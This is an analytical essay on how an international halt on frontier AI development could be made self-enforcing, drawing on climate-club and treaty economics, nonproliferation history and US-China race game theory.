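Economists have studied this problem mostly in climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) shows how weak the incentive to act alone is. A country that considers only its own losses will set its carbon price at the damage a tonne does worldwide, multiplied by the country's share of the world economy. Ten equal countries would each charge a tenth of the right price. With countries of their actual sizes, the average is about 12% of the right price.

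A treaty is the obvious remedy, but nobody can make a sovereign state sign one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that would hold without an outside enforcer and concluded that they could do little. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, explains why with a simple game. Each country either cooperates, at a cost c, or does not. Every country that cooperates adds d to the payoff of all countries, including its own. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets

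dz − c

and each of the others gets dz. Because c is larger than d, no country would cooperate alone.

Now suppose that N countries are cooperating and one leaves. The others can punish it only by giving up too. They will do that only if continuing without it would leave them no better off than having no agreement, which means that d(N − 1) − c is zero or less. Full cooperation therefore holds only if

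N ≤ 1 + c/d

If cooperating costs a country 10 and gives every country a benefit of 4, the limit is 3.5, so three countries can sustain an agreement. Each gains 2, and if one left, the other two would each lose 2 by continuing, so they would stop. If a fourth country joined, each would gain 6, but any of the four could gain 12 by leaving while the other three continued. The agreement therefore stays at three members, although 200 cooperating countries would gain 790 each.

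If the benefit is only 0.0502, an agreement of 200 countries can hold, but each country then gains just 0.04 more than the 10 it gives up. Barrett finds that, in general, nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, and the agreement is then hardly needed.

Other versions of the theory give similar results. *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade* (Eichner and Pethig) reports that the basic model allows at most three signatories. Kolstad (2014) finds that the size of countries does not change their incentives to form a coalition, but that a coalition of large countries achieves more. This is somewhat encouraging for a halt, since two countries do most frontier development.

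### Penalising those who stay out

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members penalise countries that stay out. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon the imports contain, because its purpose is to make countries join.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, cutting emissions cost so much that most regions preferred to pay the tariff. With so few members, the tariff also applied to less of an outsider's trade.

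The figures for the United States show how the penalty works. They are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| | Joins | Stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

A country that imposes a modest tariff benefits from it, partly because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. Nordhaus thinks this makes tariffs more credible than most sanctions, which also hurt the country imposing them. But the tariffs would require changes to international trade law.

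Even so, some regions stay out. India gained from the club in every version of the model Nordhaus ran, but joined in only 53% of the versions with a tariff. Canada, which depends heavily on trade, joined in 88%.

### How well does the climate theory fit AI?

In Barrett's game, every country contributes equally and contributions add up. Neither is true of a halt. Portugal's absence would make almost no difference to safety, because Portugal has no frontier laboratory, but one outsider with enough chips could undo everyone else's efforts. A state that stays out and builds nothing is an ordinary and fairly harmless free-rider, while one that trains stronger models destroys the benefit for itself as well as others. Nordhaus acknowledges that a catastrophic threshold of this kind, which the climate club model leaves out, would raise different problems.

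The threat in Barrett's game would not be believable either, since the United States and China would hardly resume racing because Portugal had refused to sign. They would need a penalty from outside the game, like Nordhaus's tariff, and withholding chips would be a good one. Members can't exclude a country from the safety of a halt, just as they can't exclude it from a stable climate, but they can stop it from getting chips. That is an advantage over climate policy, though withholding chips costs more than a tariff because Nvidia loses revenue on every chip it doesn't sell.

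The more valuable AI is, the larger the penalty for staying out has to be. In Nordhaus's example, the 4% tariff makes joining worth about $52 billion a year more to the United States, roughly a third of 1% of its output in 2011. Growth forecasts by Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs imply that three years with better models might make a country 0.2% to 2% richer. A tariff of this kind would outweigh the lower figure but not the higher one, though it would hurt smaller countries more because they trade more relative to the size of their economies. No ordinary tariff would be enough to persuade a government that expected AI to transform its economy.

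Both economists also assume that countries know how much damage they are trying to prevent, but governments disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all. A government that believes there is no danger would not consider itself a free-rider, and would expect only to lose from the halt.

### The decision for one state

A state does better by joining if

access gained + penalties avoided > gains forgone + compliance costs

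Safety does not affect the choice for a state too weak to threaten the halt, because it gets the same safety whether it joins or stays out. A state that could break the halt should also consider the danger it would create for itself by continuing to develop AI.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining gives a smaller state access worth 5 and spares it penalties worth 6, but makes it forgo gains worth 8 and spend 2 on compliance. The state joins, because the benefits total 11 and the losses total 10. Now suppose that a great power stays outside the halt. It buys what members refuse to buy from the state and sells it some of what they withhold, so the penalties fall to 4. The state now stays out, because the benefits of joining total only 9 and the losses are still 10.

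In this example the state joins whenever the penalties exceed 5. If the penalties rise in proportion to members' share of its AI trade, up to 8 if all its partners joined, the turning point is a share of 62.5%. Members have 75% of the trade in the first case and 50% in the second. Each state that joins makes the penalties heavier for those still outside, so membership might grow quickly once it passed the turning point and stall if it never got there.

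A great power outside the halt could affect the penalties for staying out, and it could also raise the gains a state forgoes by joining. Once the great power had better models than members did, a state that joined would have to do without those models. If the gains forgone rose from 8 to 9, penalties would have to exceed 6 to bring the state in.

### What MIRI offers and threatens

Access to AI chips is the main reward for joining the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Only members could own or run AI chips in quantities that might be dangerous. The treaty's technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval, even between members, in case a state built up a chip industry and then left.

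MIRI's proposal would also give members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful applications, and would give poorer members technical help and cover part of their costs. The council's members, initially the United States and China, would pay the regular budget. Other proposals use market access as an incentive. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of treaty proposals, describes one in which an international body would certify that states meet common standards, and compares it with the EU's ban on AI systems that break its rules.

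A state deciding whether to join should count access to chips only once, either as a benefit of joining or as a penalty avoided. It can buy chips today, so a promise to sell them to members is a reward only because members would refuse to sell to everyone else.

Besides chip denial, the penalties include import bans on AI services from outside countries, limits on raw materials for the AI supply chain, and ordinary sanctions. A less obvious clause covers all chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including those unrelated to AI. Members could sell these to outsiders only with the technical body's authorisation. The clause covers the processors in current phones and laptops, so a strict reading could make it hard for an outsider to import ordinary electronics. That would be a much heavier penalty than a ban on AI services, and members' own manufacturers would resist it.

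Countries outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips in member countries and use members' models over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention banning both as a possible further step. Unless members did so, a state that only wanted to use AI would lose little by staying out.

A member would have to move clusters above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities within 120 days, update a register of them every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. A member that later left would have to hand over its large clusters or disable them, so signing would be a considerable risk for a state with expensive data centres.

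### Two treaties that nearly everyone joined

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted members' trade with non-members in these chemicals, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. An outsider therefore risked losing its suppliers and export markets as more countries joined. Nearly every country did join. Barrett notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty. When Nordhaus started the climate model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the agreement collapsed in every run.

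Money mattered too. China and India held out until richer countries set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also had an extra ten years to comply.

Sceptics give the Montreal Protocol's trade rules less credit. They point out that manufacturers soon had substitutes for CFCs, and that rich countries expected fewer skin cancers to save them far more than they would spend. Barrett's theory partly supports the sceptics, since it says that a threat to punish outsiders works only when the underlying gains and losses make it credible, and negotiators can't change those. Under a halt, the only substitute for a more capable model is better use of existing ones. A country with a frontier laboratory would therefore give up more by joining a halt than a country with a refrigerator factory gave up by joining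 Montreal. A country with neither may give up less under a halt than it did under Montreal.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which has 191 parties, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade.

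Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired the bomb since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in addition to the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, though Israel probably had its first weapons shortly before the treaty opened for signature. The article argues that American power did more than the treaty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because most allies trusted the United States to defend them and so did not build their own. South Korea and Japan are reconsidering that choice now that they have less trust in American protection.

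This explains Japan and Germany well, but not South Africa, which dismantled six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 without an American guarantee. It also suggests that a middle-sized state might care less about extra chips than about protection from an outsider with better AI, which most lists of rewards for joining a halt leave out. Scher and colleagues mention security as a possible benefit of membership but don't say what members would promise.

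India's case suggests that a large country may be able to stay outside an agreement until its members give up on penalties. India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, calling it discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports. India tested more weapons in 1998, but in 2008 the group exempted it from the main restriction at American urging. By then the United States wanted India as a partner, and American companies wanted to sell it reactors.

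MIRI hopes the agreement will have at least as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would need a better record of success. Four states have built nuclear weapons outside that treaty, and Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built by an outsider as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war.

### Four states and their choices

The table gives a rough judgement of how the terms would look to four kinds of state if the United States and China halted together. It counts chips under access rather than penalties.

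| State | Access gained | Penalties avoided | Gains forgone | Compliance costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf state with large data centres | High | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| European state with one frontier laboratory | Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| India | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Low-income importer | Low | Low | Very low | Small, but large for its budget |

The Gulf state has the clearest reason to join. AI chips typically last only a few years, so its data centres would decline without new ones, and it has no leading laboratory to give up. It could also ask for a lot in return, perhaps a larger supply of chips or a seat on the council. A few hundred thousand chips are enough for a very large training run, and MIRI considers it vital to bring in countries that own that many. The state's main worry would be letting American and Chinese inspectors into buildings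 that also hold government data. If China stayed outside the halt, the Gulf state would still depend on American chips, because Huawei makes too few to replace them.

The choice is most evenly balanced for the European state. If the two leading countries stopped, a French company such as Mistral might have the best AI in the world within a few years, which it has little chance of doing while they continue. The French government would be under pressure to protect it. Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for general AI models because they feared for their companies' competitiveness.

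If France stayed out, the French company Mistral would have to develop its models without new American chips, and could then lose its customers in member countries. Because France shares a trade policy with the rest of the EU, members of the agreement could not easily put a general tariff on French goods alone. They would have to penalise the whole bloc or target French AI services. If the other EU countries had joined, they would probably press France to follow. France would probably sign if members actually cut off its chips, and stay out if they hesitated. If the United States halted alone, France would have much less reason to sign, because Chinese companies would keep advancing and giving up its own laboratory would bring little extra safety.

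On these terms India should probably join. It has no frontier laboratory, and its software companies earn much of their income from American customers, so a broad ban on AI services could be very expensive. It might also gain a lot from cheap access to computing power. But India might refuse, since it has accepted years of restrictions before rather than join a nuclear treaty that gave other countries a higher status. It could also expect members to be reluctant to punish a market of 1.4 billion people.

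The low-income importer would give up almost nothing by joining. Under the present draft, it also has almost nothing to fear from staying out, since it could still use members' models. It would join if membership cost little and brought something useful, such as computing time or trained staff. MIRI admits that monitoring would cost small countries a lot relative to their economies, and expects the founding members to do most of it early on. Nordhaus would excuse countries below a certain income from the climate club's obligations. A similar exemption would be less safe for AI, because a poor country with no rules could become a transit point for chips or a home for foreign researchers. Simpler duties, such as reporting chip imports and prosecuting smugglers, might be enough.

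Taiwan is a special case, because China would object to Taiwan signing as a state. Scher and colleagues propose the arrangement Taiwan already has for nuclear power. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but says it considers itself bound by the treaty and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States.

### Would a halt preserve the leaders' advantage?

Many governments outside the United States and China would object that a halt is unfair. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than the draft would allow. The owners could keep using and selling those models. A member without such a model could not train one, however much money or talent it had.

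The rules on smaller projects might cause more resentment. A university that wanted to adapt a downloaded model to its own language would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors unless the project was among the smallest, and it could not exceed the draft's post-training limit without an exemption. The United States and China would also receive all the information the technical body collected. Those two countries could amend the treaty between themselves, while other members could only make recommendations, so a state could later be bound by terms it had not accepted when it joined.

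Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, warns from New Delhi that countries outside the two leading powers could end up living with AI systems shaped by decisions they did not make. Chatham House says that middle powers have become less willing to support strict rules because they worry about getting access to frontier AI, and that many developing countries put access to computing power and data ahead of regulation.

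Still, a halt would bind the leading AI countries more tightly than the Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the recognised nuclear powers, which kept their weapons and for years built more despite promising to work towards disarmament. American and Chinese companies would have to stop training more powerful models, which is what they most want to do, while a country without a frontier laboratory would carry on much as before. Its gap with the leaders would stop growing. Many powerful models are also free to download, so the leading companies' advantage is smaller than the training limits suggest.

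The objection is stronger against how the draft shares power than against the halt itself. The council could admit more states, as the draft allows, and guarantee every member a fixed amount of computing time. A fixed rule would be better than bargaining because, as Nordhaus shows, disputes over shares can break up an agreement. Suppose three countries have 300 to divide and any two of them can make a deal. If each gets 100, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. A single training limit for everyone avoids this problem, but negotiating rewards country by country would bring it back.

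### Playing one side against the other

By 2026 the United States and China were both recruiting smaller states into AI groupings, though neither grouping concerned a halt. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI among countries it trusts. By mid-2026 the group had 24 signatories, including Japan, India, Britain and the European Union, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics*. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the charter of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, or WAICO. Russia, Pakistan and Iran are reportedly among its members. President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather forecasting system for 30 countries.

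Pax Silica gives its members shared investment opportunities and expects them to cooperate on export controls. WAICO is open to almost anyone and promises finance for infrastructure, according to Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026). *The AI Cold War* places Chile, a large producer of copper and lithium, in the American grouping and Indonesia, the main source of nickel, in the Chinese one. Saudi Arabia and Vietnam had joined neither.

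Kazakhstan, which has minerals that both sides want, alarmed Washington by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the State Department drafted a letter telling 35 partner countries that they could not combine Pax Silica with competing initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, says this turns the pact into a loyalty test. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, expects states to resist such a choice, because each depends on different countries for its minerals, chips, models and legal standards. She seems to be right about at least some states, since Washington felt it needed the letter.

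If the United States and its allies halted while China did not, WAICO would help China weaken the penalties. China could offer penalised countries a market for their AI services, finance for data centres and, after about a year, better models than any member had. It could not offer many chips, because it is short of them. A low-income importer might still prefer China's offer, because it needs models much more than hardware, but a Gulf state would not. Countries with minerals could also retaliate against members that penalised them by restricting exports, as China did with critical minerals during its tariff dispute with the United States.

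VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds that if climate talks among the 20 or so largest emitters broke down into two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall. Two rival AI groupings could work the same way only if both had halted. If China halted as well, the leading powers could readily reach about 50 governments through the two groupings, and Kazakhstan would no longer have to choose between them.

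## Why would a rival great power agree to stop?

Withholding chips, markets and money might get most outsiders to join a halt. It would probably not persuade China, which makes its own chips, has nuclear weapons and could supply other outsiders with models. If China continued, an American halt could last only about as long as the American lead, so a longer one would need China's agreement. Astral Codex Ten quotes PauseAI's argument that China should want a treaty that reliably stops everyone else. Whether China would want one depends on how dangerous its leaders think the AI race is and how the treaty would affect their country's position.

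### How perceived danger changes the game

Suppose two equally strong countries each choose to race or to stop, and the prize is worth V. A country that races alone gets all of it. If both race, or both stop, each gets half. If one or both race, there is a catastrophe with probability p, in which case neither country gets the prize and each loses V.

If the rival has stopped, racing is worth

(1 − p)V − pV = (1 − 2p)V

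and stopping is worth V/2, so racing pays only if p is below 25%. If the rival is racing, a country that stops gets −pV, because it still faces the danger and has no chance of the prize. A country that joins the race gets (1 − p)V/2 − pV, which is always more.

With V = 100, one country's results are:

| What the countries do | Danger of 10% | Danger of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 50 | 50 |
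| It races and the rival stops | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 35 | −10 |
| It stops and the rival races | −10 | −40 |

At 10%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 35 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only penalties or rewards from outside the game can hold an agreement together. At 40%, a country whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each country mainly needs to be sure that the other will stop.

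How sure depends on the danger. A country does better by stopping if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is more than

(1 − p) / 3p

A country that puts the danger at 30% has to be 78% confident, while one that puts it at 40% needs 50% confidence and one that puts it at 75% needs only 11%. Inspections raise this confidence, and fear of the technology lowers the amount a country needs.

The 25% threshold depends on several simplifying assumptions. One is that two countries that stop still share the whole prize, although a halt would postpone or forgo much of what advanced AI could bring. If they had only half the prize to share, racing alone would be the better choice until the danger reached 37.5%. But a government might consider extinction much worse than victory is good. If the loss were nine times the prize, the threshold would fall to 5%. The example also assumes that a second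 racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the danger from 40% to more than 60%, a country would do better to stop even if its rival kept racing.

The two countries in the model also agree on p, the level of danger, but real governments may not. If American leaders put the danger at 40% and Chinese leaders put it at 10%, China would race whatever the United States did. The United States would expect this and race too, so the less worried government would decide the outcome for both.

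### Models of an AI race

The formal study of AI races largely began with a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which competing teams choose how many safety precautions to take. In the model, the chance of disaster depends on the teams' skill, their hostility to each other and how much they know. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) argue that this model does not explain why anyone would invest in the race to begin with, and they build one that does.

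In the RAND model, two countries develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that puts less effort into limiting risk. The country that finishes first gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. Let x be the chance that a country at the baseline pace still beats one that has accelerated. Accelerating against a slower rival then brings an expected gain of

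(0.5 − x)(A − B)

If this is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, it is a stable outcome for both countries to go slowly, but also for both to accelerate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the countries can cooperate once they believe the harm exceeds 20. If the winner promised to share its technology, and B rose to 60, the gain would fall to 10, and the countries could cooperate even if they feared only half as much harm.

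Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose again in each round until someone succeeds. Cooperation is easier when success is still far off, because ordinary returns on AI then matter more than the final prize. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost by 10. If the chance of success in each round is 10%, going slowly has to bring only 1.1 more in ordinary returns than accelerating does. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring 10 more. Governments that wait for clearer signs of danger may therefore find it harder to make a deal, unless those signs also raise their estimate of the cost.

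The paper concludes that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate and each knows that the other sees the risks. This is a judgement about what governments now believe. The equations allow either game, and the paper gives no estimate of c. The slower choice is closer to pacing than to a halt, since one of the countries always finishes.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, study two countries in a technology race, one ahead of the other. Breakthroughs come at unpredictable times, and some of them harm both countries. The leader can share discoveries with the follower if the follower agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, this bargain can require a gap that is neither too small nor too large, because a follower close behind has too good a chance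 of winning to give up, while a leader far ahead has little to fear and no reason to share.

Paying the follower to stop would be simpler than sharing knowledge with it, but Stafford and Trager explain why payment can fail. A follower that receives one large payment can take the money and keep racing. If the payments are regular, the leader will stop making them once it is too far ahead for the follower to race effectively. The follower can foresee this, so it refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the deal.

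Stafford and Trager take as their example the civilian nuclear help that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers. They think this help mattered in persuading Egypt not to build nuclear weapons and Ukraine to give up those it had. Separating civilian uses from dangerous ones would be harder in AI, where the same training methods can produce a medical model or a dangerous general one.

In their bargain, the leader continues and only the follower stops. A mutual halt would protect the follower in another way. If neither country advanced, the gap would not widen, so the follower could still return to the race.

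### How dangerous does Beijing think the race is?

China publicly responded coolly to Amodei's call for pacing, but neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. On 14 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for open and inclusive AI development and warned that threat narratives and confrontation would disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*.

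The Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" in an openly hostile editorial, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports that the Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first, to widen the gap, and then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. The editorial pointed to his proposals on chips, distillation and the protection of model weights.

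That fairly describes the order in which Amodei would proceed, though the editorial treats the concern about safety as a pretext. But the newspaper also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, so it accepts that the risk exists, or at least finds it useful to mention.

Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collected similar views from Chinese experts for the same newspaper. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, did not believe any American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade thought companies were looking for a face-saving excuse because their huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute in Beijing, blamed American zero-sum thinking but added that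 no country can handle AI's challenges alone and that the large economies need to coordinate.

None of the three is an AI safety researcher, and a state newspaper chose whom to quote. Still, they doubt whether Americans are sincere. In an assurance game, a worried country keeps racing because of that doubt.

Chinese policy shows somewhat more concern than these comments do. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes Chinese AI regulation as the most extensive in the world, with compulsory registration and testing of models. But regulators first aimed to control information, and research on the safety of the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that Beijing has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, but rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep strong commitments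 as low.

A Chinese leader could also take the danger seriously and still refuse a deal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security and uses AI to manage society at home. The Party might prefer weaker AI that it fully controls to better AI under an international regime that let foreigners inspect its research and limited its military.

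Washington gives Beijing just as little reason for confidence. Concern about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But eleven days before the two leaders were due to meet, NDTV reported, Trump was blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks. Public statements are a poor guide to what leaders believe, because admitting fear would weaken a government's position in any negotiation. On the public evidence, though, neither government acts as if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 25%.

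### The second-place problem

If the United States and China both halted where they are, China would be left with the weaker models. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes an exchange in Beijing shortly before Trump's visit in May 2026. An American visitor said the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

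American leaders don't want to give up first place either. Trump believes that "whoever wins AI wins". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Anthropic sees the main task as not squandering the American advantage.

Extending the two-country example shows when these positions leave room for a deal. Suppose an agreement can divide the prize of 100 in any proportion. A country will refuse a share worth less than it expects to get from a race. That amount is its expected part of the prize if there is no catastrophe, minus the expected loss from one. The last column shows how much of the prize remains after each country gets the smallest share it would accept.

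| What each expects from a race | Danger | US needs | China needs | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect an even split | 10% | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Both expect the US to get 90% | 10% | 71 | −1 | 30 |
| US expects 90%, China expects 50% | 10% | 71 | 35 | −6 |
| US expects 90%, China expects 50% | 25% | 42.5 | 12.5 | 45 |

A deal is possible in the first two cases, but on very different terms. In the third, no division satisfies both countries because they disagree about who would win a race. Even with that disagreement, a deal becomes possible when both put the danger above about 12%. At 25%, for example, both have so much to gain from avoiding a race that the disagreement doesn't prevent a deal.

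Real negotiators can't divide the prize so neatly, and a country that was ahead might later break its promise to share. But the example shows that countries in unequal positions can still reach a deal, unless both are optimistic about their chances and neither is very afraid.

China has some reason for optimism. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic's reply to the AI Futures Project, lists industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity, drones, industrial robots and older types of chip. The critic doubts that a rising and confident country would accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. But these strengths could also make second place in AI easier to accept. A halt would stop the American lead in models from growing while Chinese factories kept improving, which could make a halt more attractive to China and less attractive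 to the United States.

### Threatening to throttle Chinese AI

Since China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, the United States needs some way to penalize it for refusing a fairer one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) propose that the United States be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI development unless China agrees to mutual pacing. The threat is meant to bring about the cooperation they had already argued for in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), which called international collaboration the rational American response to DeepSeek's success.

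Washington already has most of the tools, from chip controls to action against distillation, and it can offer Beijing looser export controls in return. That was China's clearest request before the September summit, and it had separately sought relief on high-bandwidth memory, according to the blog post *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*.

In the bargaining example, throttling moves the countries from the first row of the table towards the second. China expects less from a race and would settle for less, but the United States expects more, so its demands rise from 35 to 71. The threat works only if Chinese leaders believe the controls would hurt China. If they think they can get round the controls, the countries end up in the third row, with no deal.

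Some signs suggest that China would agree to stop. After the United States cut off much of China's access to rented chips in November 2026, the Hang Seng Tech Index of Chinese technology shares fell by 13% in two weeks, led by Alibaba, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that the renewed controls were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. This evidence is early, and the fall in share prices mainly reflects investors' fears.

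China can retaliate, however. It supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many Chinese data-centre components. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says that Trump backed down in the 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively. It describes the November rule as a compromise, meant to tighten weak controls without antagonising Beijing too much. An American threat to go much further would be more believable if the United States had other suppliers of those minerals and parts.

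The promise to lift chip controls also has to be believable. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to continue whatever they do, they gain nothing by slowing down. That suspicion is reasonable, because the United States began restricting chips years before anyone in its government discussed pacing, and Amodei presents the controls as a way to stay ahead. An agreement would have to state which controls would end, and when.

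Lifting the controls on chip sales is also riskier than imposing them. China could restart a training run after a deal collapsed, but the United States could not take back the chips it had sold. Renting China computing power in monitored data centres would be safer because the owner could end the access, though Beijing might dislike the arrangement for the same reason.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests adjusting the quality of exported chips to match what China can make itself, a milder kind of throttling meant to keep the American advantage in computing power fixed. But that would leave China permanently in second place, which it is supposed to be unwilling to accept.

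Sheehan objects to any trade of safety for chips, because safety work takes sustained effort and officials who did it only as a concession would do it badly. Sheehan would instead have each country improve safety for its own reasons and share methods for testing dangerous capabilities. The objection is strong for safety research, where inspectors could not easily tell good work from bad. It is weaker for a halt, because a company that stops a training run reluctantly has still stopped it.

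### What Plan A offers China

Plan A relies more on rewards. China would get access to American research and time to catch up before the two countries advanced together. Astral Codex Ten suggests China might agree because it shares American worries about disruption and catastrophe, and because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.

A tie in AI might not keep the countries equal in other ways. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Plan A would address this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. Negotiators would then bargain over economic power as well as AI.

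Friedman's main objection is that the terms that make Plan A attractive to China make it unacceptable to the United States. The United States would give up research secrets, its lead and perhaps first place. If it kept a decisive advantage, China would see the deal as containment. Inspections can't solve this, because they can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but not whether those promises are worth making. Plan A gives its authors' individual estimates of the chance that it will happen, which range from 3% to 15%.

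In the example, if the United States expects to win 90% of the prize in a race, an American president would have to believe the danger is above 21% to prefer an equal share, worth 50. Plan A's story assumes such a belief, because it has American leaders choose wisely while other countries follow their interests. It therefore doesn't explain why the United States would agree, which is the half of the bargain that Friedman finds least likely.

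Replying to the critical post, a member of the AI Futures Project conceded that the case for Chinese agreement would be much weaker if China caught up, or failed to realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the country falling behind is usually more eager for one. The best moment might be when neither government is confident of winning. Stafford and Trager's warning about too small a gap applies less here, since both countries would be stopping.

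The critic also thinks Plan A is incomplete, because each country could destroy the other's computing power but they have no procedure for settling disputes first. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for models to keep learning while in use. American officials want to ban the method and Chinese officials don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. Governments normally sign agreements to avoid such contests. The critic expects each country to reject any procedure the other liked.

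The project member answered that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited better designs. The reply does not address how the arrangement would look before it was in place. The danger from AI is uncertain and spread over time, while the power to wreck a rival's economy would exist as soon as the system was ready. Friedman adds that placing data centres where the other side could easily destroy them might tempt someone to strike first during a false alarm.

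Friedman also doubts that either government could do what it promised. American courts protect data centres as private property, and the Chinese state is poor at disclosing its military work. The story nevertheless assumes that the US government can direct companies as China's does, and that China would be as open to auditors as the United States. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that both sides can reverse, including some conditional relief from export controls.

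A plain halt would need fewer joint decisions than Plan A, because a single training limit leaves less to argue about than a ceiling that keeps rising. But it would leave China behind the United States. As a compromise, the United States could stop first and China could stop once it caught up, probably nine months to a year later. The United States would then lose its lead but nothing more, provided China kept its word.

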